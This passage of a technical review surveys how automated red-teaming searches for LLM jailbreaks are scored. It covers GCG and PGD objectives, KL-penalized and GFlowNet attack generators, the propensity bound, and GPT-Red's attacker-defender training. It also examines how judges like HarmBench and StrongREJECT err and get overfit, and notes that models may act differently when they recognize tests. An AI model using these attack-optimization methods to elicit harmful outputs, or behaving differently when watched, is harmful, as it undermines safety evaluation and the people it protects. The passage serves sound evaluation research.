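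HarmSig also learned from judges, so it may share mistakes with StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, the judges that measured success. Neither was among its three teachers, and two people who read the responses ECHO elicited from two other models largely agreed with the HarmBench classifier, but all these judges could still make similar mistakes.

### What the judged objective costs

Generating and judging responses makes each step slower. Geisler and colleagues timed a GCG step at 1.3 seconds with the fixed opening. With judged responses, a step took 2.6 seconds when the responses were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Computing the likelihood of the longer responses for all 512 altered prompts took 8.9 of those 13.2 seconds. The judged objective still had the higher success rate on Llama 3 8B at most running times, including when ordinary GCG could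 run for 5,000 steps.

An attacker can also use the same compute to sample more responses from a prompt. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step with judged responses takes as much compute as sampling 392 responses, compared with 92 for an ordinary GCG step. A prompt that elicits a harmful response 5% of the time has a 92% chance of eliciting at least one in 50 samples. Raising its rate to 50% would add 45 percentage points to the success rate for a single sample but only 8 points for 50 samples. Beyer and colleagues found that sampling more responses raised the success rate of existing attacks by up to 37 points for the same amount of compute, so an attack that samples only one response at the end is a weak baseline for an objective that takes a lot of compute.

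With many samples, even a score that ignores harm can do well. Beyer and colleagues tried maximizing the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response. With one sample, this succeeded on 29% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 37% for the compliant-opening objective. With 50 samples, it succeeded on 84%, compared with 79%. In this approach, the judge is used at the end to find the harmful response among many.

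They also found that GCG with a fixed opening mostly reduces refusals and hardly makes the remaining answers more harmful. Using a judge's score as the objective should do both, but their curves for it looked very similar, and they have no explanation. The judge's scores may give too little guidance once a model complies. Geisler and colleagues observed that the HarmBench classifier's scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1. Log-odds of −10 and −5 become rewards of 0.00005 and 0.007, so a response much closer to harmful gets almost no extra reward. They tried to reduce this problem by also scoring the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each response, but short beginnings often scored zero.

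HarmSig was designed to give graded scores for this reason. The ECHO test didn't include a yes-or-no judge, so it doesn't show how much the grading contributed.

Judge errors do the most damage when harm is rare. If a judge wrongly flags a share $\epsilon$ of harmless responses, a true rate of $p$ is measured as $\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p$. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) applies this correction to jailbreak measurements. With 1% false alarms and a true rate of 0.01%, about 99 of every 100 flagged responses are harmless. The distribution $\pi$ then consists almost entirely of the judge's mistakes, and the search starts by making those mistakes more likely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that surface features can fool automated judges, so there may be many such mistakes for a search to find.

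The PGD experiments show how much a search can overfit to its own judge. Geisler and colleagues used a smaller HarmBench judge during these searches and the main HarmBench classifier afterwards. On Gemma 1.1 2B, 96% of the attacks succeeded according to the smaller judge, but only 70% did according to the main classifier when it was given responses of the same length. With the fixed opening, which no judge had influenced, the two figures were 66% and 58%. The judged objective therefore raised the success rate by 30 percentage points according to the judge used in the search, but by only 12 according to the main classifier.

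## Setting the reward for a model trained to red-team

Most of the searches described so far return a prompt. A model trained to write prompts is instead a distribution over prompts, so its reward affects how varied the findings are as well as how well each one works. If the model writes prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the prompt earns a reward $R(x)$, training raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[R(x)] = \sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x)$$

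This sum is largest when all the probability is on the single best prompt. Moving some probability to a second prompt that exposes a different fault but earns 0.89 instead of 0.90 lowers the sum. A red team that wants a list of faults would get the same fault over and over.

The usual counterweight is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prompt-writing model and an ordinary language model $p_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the best possible distribution is

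$$\pi^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\lambda}$$

Suppose two prompts are equally natural and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The model writes the higher-reward one 2.7 times as often when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when $\lambda$ is 0.01. A weak penalty therefore allows almost as much repetition as no penalty.

### The early trade-off between success and variety

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to check the replies for offensive content. Without further training, the question writer produced 500,000 questions, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty they tried raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", for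 example asking what someone would do if they were invisible. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

Their reward was $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This reward has no upper limit, so it favors replies with $r$ extremely close to 1. A question whose replies score 0.999 half the time and 0 otherwise gets an average reward of 3.45, while one whose replies always score 0.95 gets 3.00, even though the second elicits replies classified as offensive twice as often.

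*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment with much smaller models. It measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is higher when the questions are worded more alike. Reinforcement learning took a model that drew offensive replies 42% of the time to 69%, but the questions became less varied, with Self-BLEU rising from 51 to 59. A model that started at 3.7% reached only 4.2%, because the reward gives training little to learn from when success is rare.

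### Rewarding novelty

A direct remedy is to add a reward for varied prompts. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) added a term that rewards distance between the prompts in a batch, measured as the cosine distance between the target model's internal representations of them. In an experiment on toxic text, prompts trained with this term drew toxic completions 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for unprompted text. Without the term, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you" and drew no toxic completions. In a second experiment, on false statements, 61 of 100 prompts were identical without the term.

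Variety therefore helped the search succeed, probably because a model that has settled on one useless prompt stops trying others. But the diversity term didn't fully prevent repetition, and many of the prompts were barely grammatical. Odd wording can also increase the distance between the prompts' representations without exposing different faults.

A batch term compares prompts only with others written at the same time. Later methods also compare them with earlier ones, so a successful prompt loses its novelty as the model repeats it. *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes a curiosity-driven method that rewards novelty in both meaning and word sequences. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) get some of the variety from outside the reward. A language model first writes a varied list of goals, each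 with its own rules for judging success. The attacking model then earns a reward for reaching its goal in a way that differs from past attempts. Because the list already makes the model pursue different failures, the novelty term only has to vary how the model elicits each one.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, report that novelty rewards are hard to balance. In their tests, such methods either collapsed onto a few similar prompts or produced varied prompts that didn't work. They instead trained the model to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, using a method called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Their reward is

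$$R(x) = \exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\log c(x, y)\bigr]\Bigr) \cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $c(x,y)$ is a classifier's probability that response $y$ is toxic. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how sharply the reward favors toxic responses and natural prompts. If two equally natural prompts have toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the model should write the first 1.5 times as often with $\beta$ at 1, and 58 times as often with $\beta$ at 0.1. Averaging the logarithms also favors reliable prompts. Two responses that score 0.9 and 0.001 count as 0.03, less than two that score 0.3.

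Training lowers the squared difference

$$\bigl(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\bigr)^2$$

where $Z$ is a number that the training also learns. If the difference is zero for every prompt, then $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is the desired proportion.

The two constants are hard to set. Lee and colleagues show three grammatical prompts with almost the same toxicity reward but log-probabilities as text of about −83, −88 and −26. If these values enter the reward unscaled, the model should write the third prompt about 10^25 times as often as the first. But giving naturalness less weight lets in gibberish that fools the classifier.

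Their solution is a second stage. They keep every first-stage prompt that passes a threshold on both toxicity and naturalness, then retrain the original model to imitate the whole collection, weighting each prompt equally. This takes under 5% of the training time. Target models that learned to refuse these prompts also resisted attacks from other reinforcement learning methods, which suggests that the collection covers a wide range of attacks.

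The GFlowNet objective is more similar to a KL penalty than it sounds, because the distribution $\pi^*$ above is also proportional to a reward. Much of the practical difference probably comes from training. A GFlowNet can keep learning from stored prompts that the model no longer writes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning loses them.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) reports that GFlowNet training is unstable and that noisy rewards speed up collapse. Its method removes $Z$ by comparing prompts in pairs, which works because $\log \pi(x) - \log R(x)$ should be the same for every prompt. It also masks unreliable rewards and adds a term that discourages gibberish.

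### Investigators that work from a rubric

The investigator of Li and colleagues, which wrote prompts for exact strings, can also take a rubric $q$ and a desired answer $a$. The target model gives its greedy response $y$, and the reward is the log-probability that a second model, the verifier, gives the desired answer after reading it:

$$\log p_v(a \mid q, y)$$

Training the investigator directly on this reward did not improve on the supervised model it started from, and both averaged −1.13. Li and colleagues therefore trained one model to write responses that satisfy the rubric and another to write prompts that make the target produce those responses. This raised the average score to −0.70, slightly above the −0.77 of the prompts they had built the rubrics from. Once there is a specific response to elicit, the hard search becomes the string problem, for which the target's own probabilities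 give a graded score.

The tests covered 3,600 rubrics about common misconceptions and 3,804 about signs of personality disorders. With 25 prompts per rubric, the full method elicited 85.2% of the misconceptions and 80.7% of the signs. The supervised model alone reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so most of the success came from imitation and repeated attempts. Combining three rounds of training raised the misconception rate to 93%, but this used 75 prompts per rubric instead of 25.

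To make the prompts more varied, Li and colleagues used the same penalty they used for exact strings. It subtracts a multiple of $\log p_{\text{old}}(x \mid y)$ from the reward, where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the average of the earlier investigators, so prompts that those investigators were likely to produce earn less reward. The table shows the effect on 50 harmful requests. Entropy measures how widely an investigator spreads its probability over prompts.

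| Investigator | Success with the best of 25 prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 42% | 0.333 |
| Round 1 | 98% | 0.299 |
| Round 2 | 88% | 0.287 |
| Round 3 | 80% | 0.394 |
| Round 4 | 86% | 0.551 |
| All four rounds combined | 98% | 2.079 |

The variety came from combining rounds that had each settled on a different approach, since no single round was very varied. Finding a different approach lowered the later rounds' success rates by 10 to 18 points. A red team can use this method when it has no good measure of distance between prompts, because the earlier investigators provide one.

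### A bound for behaviors too rare to sample

Like the judged scores for a single prompt, these rewards give no guidance until a sample shows the behavior, which may never happen if the behavior is rare. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed the propensity bound (PRBO) for such cases in June 2025. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language. Agents trained with it found ordinary-seeming prompts that led open-weight models to encourage self-harm.

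The method samples responses from a proposal $q$, a model that shows the behavior more readily, and corrects for how unlikely the target $p$ would be to write them. Let $S(x,y)$ be a judge's score, shifted so that a perfect response gets 0 and the worst gets −100, and let $\lambda$ now be the weight on that score. The quantity to bound is

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\bigl[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\bigr]$$

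A perfect response contributes 1 to this average, and a poor one contributes almost nothing, so $V$ is roughly the probability of a perfect response. Importance sampling rewrites it as an average over the proposal's responses, provided that the proposal can produce everything the target can:

$$V(x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\right]$$

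Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log V(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\bigl[\lambda S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the bound, and the reward is an estimate of it from each sampled response. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $q$ to the target's own responses reweighted by $e^{\lambda S}$. The bound is therefore exact when the proposal produces the responses the target would produce on the rare occasions when it shows the behavior.

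Suppose the target gives harmful response A with probability 0.0008, B with probability 0.0002, and C with probability 10^−12, and otherwise refuses. The true probability of harm is about 0.001, whose natural logarithm is −6.91. Each harmful response gets a perfect score, and a refusal scores zero.

| Proposal's probabilities for A, B and C | Bound | Bound as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
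| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −7.13 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0 | −8.05 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | −16.58 | 0.00000006 |

Favoring the wrong response lowers the bound only a little as long as the target might have written that response. Half of the last proposal's samples are a response the target would almost never write, so its bound is about 16,000 times too low.

Long responses make this worse because small differences in wording add up. If the proposal differs from the reweighted target by 0.1 nats per token, then over 500 tokens the bound is too low by a factor of e^50, which makes it useless as an estimate of frequency. It could still be used to train an investigator if the gap is similar for all prompts, because training needs only their ranking. If the gap varies, the investigator can raise its reward by finding prompts on which the proposal and the reweighted target agree, regardless of what they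 write.

The weight $\lambda$ must be large enough that the investigator doesn't do better by eliciting nothing. Suppose harmful responses have a log-ratio of −150, so their total reward is −150. With $\lambda$ at 1.1, a prompt after which both models give the same harmless answer gets a higher reward, −110. But if $\lambda$ is very large, the log-ratio correction has little effect, and the investigator mostly learns to elicit the behavior from the proposal model, which shows it readily anyway.

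Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, found the method very sensitive to these settings. They trained investigators for one prohibited behavior with 17 combinations of weight and estimator, and only two combinations produced any successful prompts in the final test. The best investigator, trained with the weight $\lambda$ at 1.1, succeeded with 19.9% of its prompts. Changing $\lambda$ to 1.3 reduced this to 0.8%, and changing it to 0.9 reduced it to zero. Each combination was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

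Both successful settings used a combined estimator, which also samples a response from the target and subtracts log 2 from the larger of the two rewards. The result is still a lower bound because, before taking logarithms, each reward is an unbiased estimate of $V$, and half the larger of two positive numbers is never more than their average. The proposal's sample guides the search while successes are rare, and the target's sample guides it once they become common.

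Burzyński and colleagues compared the propensity bound with two methods whose only reward is the judge's score. Direct training uses the original target from the start. Their curriculum starts with a version of the target that rarely refuses and moves to harder versions as the investigator improves, ending with the original. When each investigator had a single behavior to elicit, the curriculum had the highest average success rate in all twelve combinations of target and behavior, though that rate was sometimes below 1%. The propensity bound and direct training each succeeded in only one of the twelve.

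The ranking changed when each investigator trained on eight behaviors together. The table shows how often each investigator's prompts elicited 39 behaviors it hadn't trained on.

| Target | Direct training | Curriculum | Propensity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

Many of the single-behavior investigators trained with the bound kept refusing to write prompts. Removing these refusals before training led to success in only one of three runs on the one behavior tested, so refusals weren't the only problem. Easier behaviors in a mixed set may teach an investigator skills it can use on harder ones, which would also explain why direct training did so well on gpt-oss-120b.

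### When the reward rises without the behavior

A model trained against a classifier has many thousands of attempts to find the classifier's mistakes. Casper and colleagues trained a prompt writer to elicit false statements, as judged by a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims. The classifier labeled 95% of the resulting completions false, compared with 61% of the target model's ordinary output. Yet the completions showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic or described violent events and made no claim that could be true or false, and the classifier had no third label for such text.

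They then had people label 20,000 of the target's own statements as true, false or neither by common knowledge, and trained a new classifier on the labels. The share of completions labeled false rose from 30% to 74%, and many were about US politics and resembled misinformation. This reward was clearly better, but the 74% still comes from the classifier itself. Almost none of its training examples were political, and it had correctly labeled only 44% of the false statements in a validation set. When ChatGPT supplied the labels instead of people, the prompt writer again found text that the classifier called false but that did not tend to be false.

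Rubrics have similar gaps. The criterion in one of Li and colleagues' rubrics was whether a response supported the claim that a vampire's bite turns its victim into a vampire. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target continued the story. The continuation satisfied the rubric, but a model that plays along with fiction hasn't necessarily made a factual error. The first self-harm judge for *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in open-weight models, counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. In each of several rounds, a person labeled what the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric wherever the judge had disagreed with those labels.

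Some exploits involve the prompt rather than the response. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. For jailbreaks, the reward is a rubric score for how close the response comes to a maximally harmful answer. Two filters reject prompts that could earn this reward too easily. One removes prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a change such as a translation, which is equivalent to asking a model to repeat a string. The other removes prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation. For prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an agent reads, an attack gets no reward if it changes anything that a real attacker couldn't reach.

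The variety in GPT-Red's attacks comes mainly from the models it trains against. These models, called defenders, train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting, so an attack stops earning rewards once they learn to resist it. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths gave it an incentive to find each one's weaknesses. Attacks found against one of nine defenders often failed when Wallace and colleagues replayed them on the other eight. This shows that the attacker adapted to each defender, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of attack it found against any one of them.

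### Worst cases and frequencies

A red-teaming result can answer two different questions about a behavior $B$:

$$\text{worst case} = \max_x P(B \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{frequency} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[P(B \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of prompts that people actually send. Suppose one prompt elicits the behavior 60% of the time but appears once in a billion conversations, while a common type of question makes up 5% of conversations and elicits it 0.1% of the time. The first matters more for defending against an attacker, who can send it on purpose. The second causes the behavior about 80,000 times as often in ordinary use.

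The success rate of a trained red-teaming model is an average over the prompts it writes, which training has made more likely to elicit failures. The 40% that Perez and colleagues reached therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot insulted 40% of its users. Their 3.7% is closer to a frequency, but only for questions that a language model wrote. Anthropic defines a similar rate for Bloom, its tool for generating behavioral tests, as the share of test conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for a behavior. People can use such a rate to compare models on similar scenarios, but users may rarely create those scenarios.

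Estimating even a single prompt's success rate requires new samples, separate from those used in the search. If 1,000 prompts each elicit a behavior 1% of the time and a search tries each one once, about ten will succeed on their only try and so appear to work every time. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore sampled many new responses for the patterns in their catalog, and found rates from 1% to nearly 100%. But an attacker can retry a prompt that rarely works. In one of Burzyński and colleagues' tests, the chance of success rose from 0.9% with one attempt to 25% with 32.

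In principle, sampling in proportion to reward can connect the two questions. If the reward for a prompt is $D(x)\,P(B \mid x)$, the constant $Z$ in the GFlowNet loss is the sum of this reward over all prompts, which equals the frequency of the behavior. In practice, $D$ is unknown, the probability a language model assigns to a prompt is a rough substitute, and the constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ distort the sum. If the behavior is common enough to appear in a sample of real conversations, scoring that sample is simpler.

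Researchers can also study what makes a behavior more likely without estimating its overall frequency. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measures how twelve features of a model's situation affect its tendency toward unsanctioned behavior. The paper takes steps to avoid circular analysis, which means using the same data to find a pattern and to confirm it. A red team would make this mistake if it chose scenarios because they had produced a failure and then reported the failure rate from those same runs.

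How common a prompt is only partly determines whether a finding carries over to real use. In a 2026 post on its audits, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment and whether the model would behave the same way there. A model may act differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic chose its main cases from conversations in which the model didn't mention being tested, but acknowledges that this can't rule out that the model recognized the test in subtler ways.

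## Checking that the score tracks the behavior

A researcher can test a score on the target model before relying on it in a long search. The six checks below require a few short trial searches, a few hundred saved responses, and a way of judging those responses that was not used in the search. It helps to decide beforehand which results would count against the score.

### Plot the score against an independent judgment

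To check the score, a researcher can save prompts and their scores from every stage of a trial search, not only the best prompts. The researcher then samples responses to each prompt and has a person or a separate judge label whether each response shows the behavior, without seeing the scores. If the score tracks the behavior, higher-scoring prompts elicit it more often.

If the behavior doesn't become more common as the score improves, that is evidence that the score tracks it poorly. Zhu and colleagues found that, for the standard compliant opening, the failure rate changed little as the loss fell and stayed above 80% even at the lowest losses.

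It is best to plot each request separately, because a search only compares prompts for the same request. Suppose prompts for an easy request score about −2 and succeed 80% of the time, while prompts for a hard one score about −10 and succeed 5% of the time. A plot of both together slopes upward even if raising the score never increases the success rate for either request.

The labeled responses also have to include failed attempts to elicit the behavior. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people rate responses from different stages of jailbreak searches and found that harmfulness didn't consistently rise as the searches went on. But they labeled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which removed most refusals. Their result suggests that these searches don't make compliant answers more harmful, but it can't show whether they make compliance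 more common.

### Force the score to its best value

A researcher can run this check by supplying the compliant opening directly, as described earlier. For a score that penalizes refusals, they can block the refusal phrases during decoding and read what the model writes instead. For a judge's score, they can read the highest-scoring responses in an existing collection.

The score is wrong if inputs that maximize it don't elicit the behavior. Even when they do, this checks the score only at its maximum, so a plot of behavior against score is still needed to check lower values.

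### Change only the scorer

One way to test a score is to compare it with another in two searches that use the same starting points, proposals and number of steps. ECHO made this comparison and found that scoring the harmfulness of the response instead of a compliant opening raised success from 8% to 59%. If a simpler score did just as well, that would count against the more complex one.

To keep the comparison fair, the searches should also be compared at equal running time if one score takes longer to compute. Penalty weights and other settings should be tuned separately for each score, and the final judge should be unrelated to both scores.

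### Shift and rescale the logits

One test is to subtract each saved input's mean logit from all of its logits and recompute the scores. If the inputs change rank, the score depends on the overall level of the logits, which can't affect the output. Adding the same number to every input's logits wouldn't reveal the problem, because all the scores would rise together.

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change a classifier's decisions or a language model's greedy output. If a trial search succeeds much more or less often on the rescaled logits than on the originals, as in Croce and Hein's experiment, the scale is affecting the search, and a low success rate is poor evidence of robustness. This test doesn't apply to sampled responses, because rescaling changes their probabilities.

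### Compare with random search

One baseline replaces the score with a random number and keeps the rest of the search unchanged. Another sends the unaltered request repeatedly and counts a success if any response is harmful. If a single response is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of at least one harmful response in $K$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 1%, 392 tries give a 98% chance of success.

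Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take the number 392 from a published comparison of two attacks. One attack took the best of 392 responses per request and reached 89%, while GCG, with one response per request, reached 31%. The difference in the number of tries could by itself produce a gap like this.

They also tried repeated sampling on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 160 requests from a published study of 17 jailbreak methods. They sampled 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2, and at least one succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the study reached 88%, and most were below 60%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two tests used different judges and some of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). But if a search can't beat repeated sampling with the same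 number of responses, its results don't show that the score helps.

### Evaluate under the decoding used in deployment

Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under 49 different decoding settings. With one response per request, success stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but with the best of 49 responses, it rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised the probability for others slightly above zero, which can be enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. For example, two requests with success probabilities of 0.4 and 0 have the same average as two with 0.2 each, but after 49 tries, almost certainly only one request in the first pair will have succeeded at least once, compared with both in the second.

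A score fails this check if its highest-scoring prompts lose their advantage under the temperature, response length, system prompt and filters that users encounter. Geisler and colleagues evaluate only greedy responses and acknowledge that a harmful greedy response doesn't mean that sampled ones will be harmful.

### How judges go wrong

Most of these checks depend on a judge, whose errors can be larger than the differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues compared three existing judges, from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, with their 800 hand labels. Of these, only the JailbreakBench judge is a general model, Llama-3-70B, with written instructions. They also built their own judge by giving Llama-3.1-70B instructions that emphasize complete and faithful answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the labels.

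| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.5% | 84.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 94.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Their own | 94.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 86.0% |

StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the existing judges on average, although Zhu and colleagues had chosen its cutoff to fit these same labels. All the judges did worst on Gemma-2, where a true success rate of about 10% came out as nearly 40%. (The figures don't quite fit together, because a judge that disagrees with the labels on 24% of responses can't misstate the rate by more than 24 points.)

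None of the existing judges scored a direct refusal as a success. Their false positives came from incomplete and unfaithful answers, which made up most of Gemma-2's responses. In one example, the model answered a request about planting a bomb with advice on choosing and watering seeds. All three judges flagged the answer as harmful, and StrongREJECT scored it 0.93 out of 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers built these judges on responses from older models, which mostly either refused or complied.

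A high agreement rate can hide this problem. If 10% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls every response harmless agrees with people 90% of the time, which is better than any judge in the Gemma-2 column. It is more useful to know the hit rate $h$, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

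$$h\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha)$$

Suppose two models both have a true rate $\alpha$ of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If $h$ and $f$ are 0.76 and 0.16 on one model and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other, the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. A researcher who measures $h$ and $f$ separately for each model and attack can solve the formula for $\alpha$.

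Using 6,642 human labels, Schwinn and colleagues found that four judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests. But the test included only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The result therefore applies to hard cases and doesn't contradict the higher agreement rates in the table. The paper also states that 78% of the flagged responses were harmful, but its counts give 22%.

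False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N sampling tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, 1,000 harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Schwinn and colleagues corrected success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The correction ignores harmful responses that the judge missed, so it may lower the success rates too much. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

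Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. When three judges misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too.

Changing the model behind a judge can also change the measured success rate. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the judging instructions fixed and tried three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters as the judge. The reported success rate of I-GCG, a variant of GCG, ranged from 6% to 88%.

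One proposed method splits the judgment of whether a response is harmful into smaller steps. A model reads only the response and reconstructs the request it would answer. In a separate call, the model writes five decoy requests that resemble the original request but ask for something different. The judge then compares the reconstruction with each decoy in turn and picks whichever of the two asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. The response counts as harmful if the judge picks the reconstruction in most of the comparisons.

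With this method, the range for I-GCG shrank to 12 points, and the scores were closer to human labels than those of the other methods Davis and colleagues tested. The method can miss harmful answers that are too incomplete to reconstruct a request from. Larger judge models might vary less than these three did.

### Using one judge as both reward and final measure

If a search exploits a judge's mistakes, scoring the results with the same judge won't reveal them. Geisler and colleagues used one judge to guide the search and score its results with GCG, but used two different judges with PGD. Guiding the search by a judge's rating of the whole response, instead of aiming for a fixed opening, raised success by an average of 25 points with GCG and 16 with PGD. Using the same judge for both steps could explain the larger gain with GCG, but the two attacks also change prompts in different ways.

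The PGD runs are a better test because both judges scored responses from the same searches. The table shows, for each judge, how many points the judged objective gained over the fixed opening.

| Model | Judge used in the search, 128 tokens | Main classifier, 128 tokens | Main classifier, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 30 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41 | 23 | 30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
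| Llama 3 8B | 1 | −7 | 12 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 18 | 9 | 16 |

On responses of the same length, the average gain was about half as large under the main classifier as under the search's own judge. On Llama 3, the search's judge showed a gain of 1 point and the main classifier showed a loss of 7. When the main classifier scored 512 tokens, most of the average gain returned, perhaps because some harmful content came later in the response. Two judges should therefore be compared on the same text. Both judges come from HarmBench, so they may share mistakes that a judge from another project would catch.

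Geisler and colleagues looked at randomly chosen successes and saw no systematic problem with the judge, but at least one of the printed examples is a doubtful success. The request is for a way to download files from a piracy site without getting caught, and the answer opens with advice to choose legal content and avoid copyrighted files.

Scoring the saved responses again with other judges is an easy safeguard. Zhu and colleagues did this for their chosen openings, using the three existing judges and their own. When GCG wrote the whole prompt, the chosen openings raised success under every judge, but the size of the gain depended on the judge. It ranged from 44 to 70 points on Llama-3 and from 6 to 21 points on Llama-3.1.

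### Human validation and judges that disagree

Wu and colleagues had two annotators read ECHO's top-ranked responses to 100 requests on each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, without seeing any automatic scores. The HarmBench classifier counted 71.0% of the 200 responses as successes, and the annotators counted 70.5% and 72.5%. The classifier's labels matched the annotators' on 94.5% and 91.5% of individual responses, and the annotators agreed with each other on 95.0%.

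Two judges who each call 71% of responses harmful at random would agree 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. Kappa was 0.87 between the classifier and one annotator, 0.79 between the classifier and the other, and 0.88 between the two annotators, so on these responses the classifier was nearly as reliable as a second person.

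The human check left out Gemma-3-12B, the model on which the automatic judges disagreed most clearly. With the best of 25 prompts per request, HarmBench counted 81.5% of requests to this model as successes, the second-highest rate of the five models tested. The model's average StrongREJECT score was 0.70, the lowest of the five. Gemma-3 therefore looks like the second least safe model according to HarmBench but the safest according to StrongREJECT.

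Wu and colleagues explain that HarmBench tends to count a response as a success if it engages with the harmful request, while StrongREJECT measures whether the response contains usable detail. Gemma-3 often engaged without giving much detail. On misinformation requests from the HarmBench set, its success rate was 97% but its average StrongREJECT score was 0.53.

This explanation is plausible for Gemma-3 but doesn't fit the GPT-5.4 test, where the best of 25 prompts averaged 0.56 on StrongREJECT but HarmBench counted only 10% of requests as successes. If HarmBench were the more lenient judge, its figure should be the higher of the two. Human labels for both models would help explain the disagreement.

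Human labelers also need a clear standard. The labelers for Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't work in practice. Zhu and colleagues required a complete, detailed and realistic answer. The same response could count as a success in one study and a failure in the other, even if both sets of labelers applied their standards correctly.

### What a failed search shows

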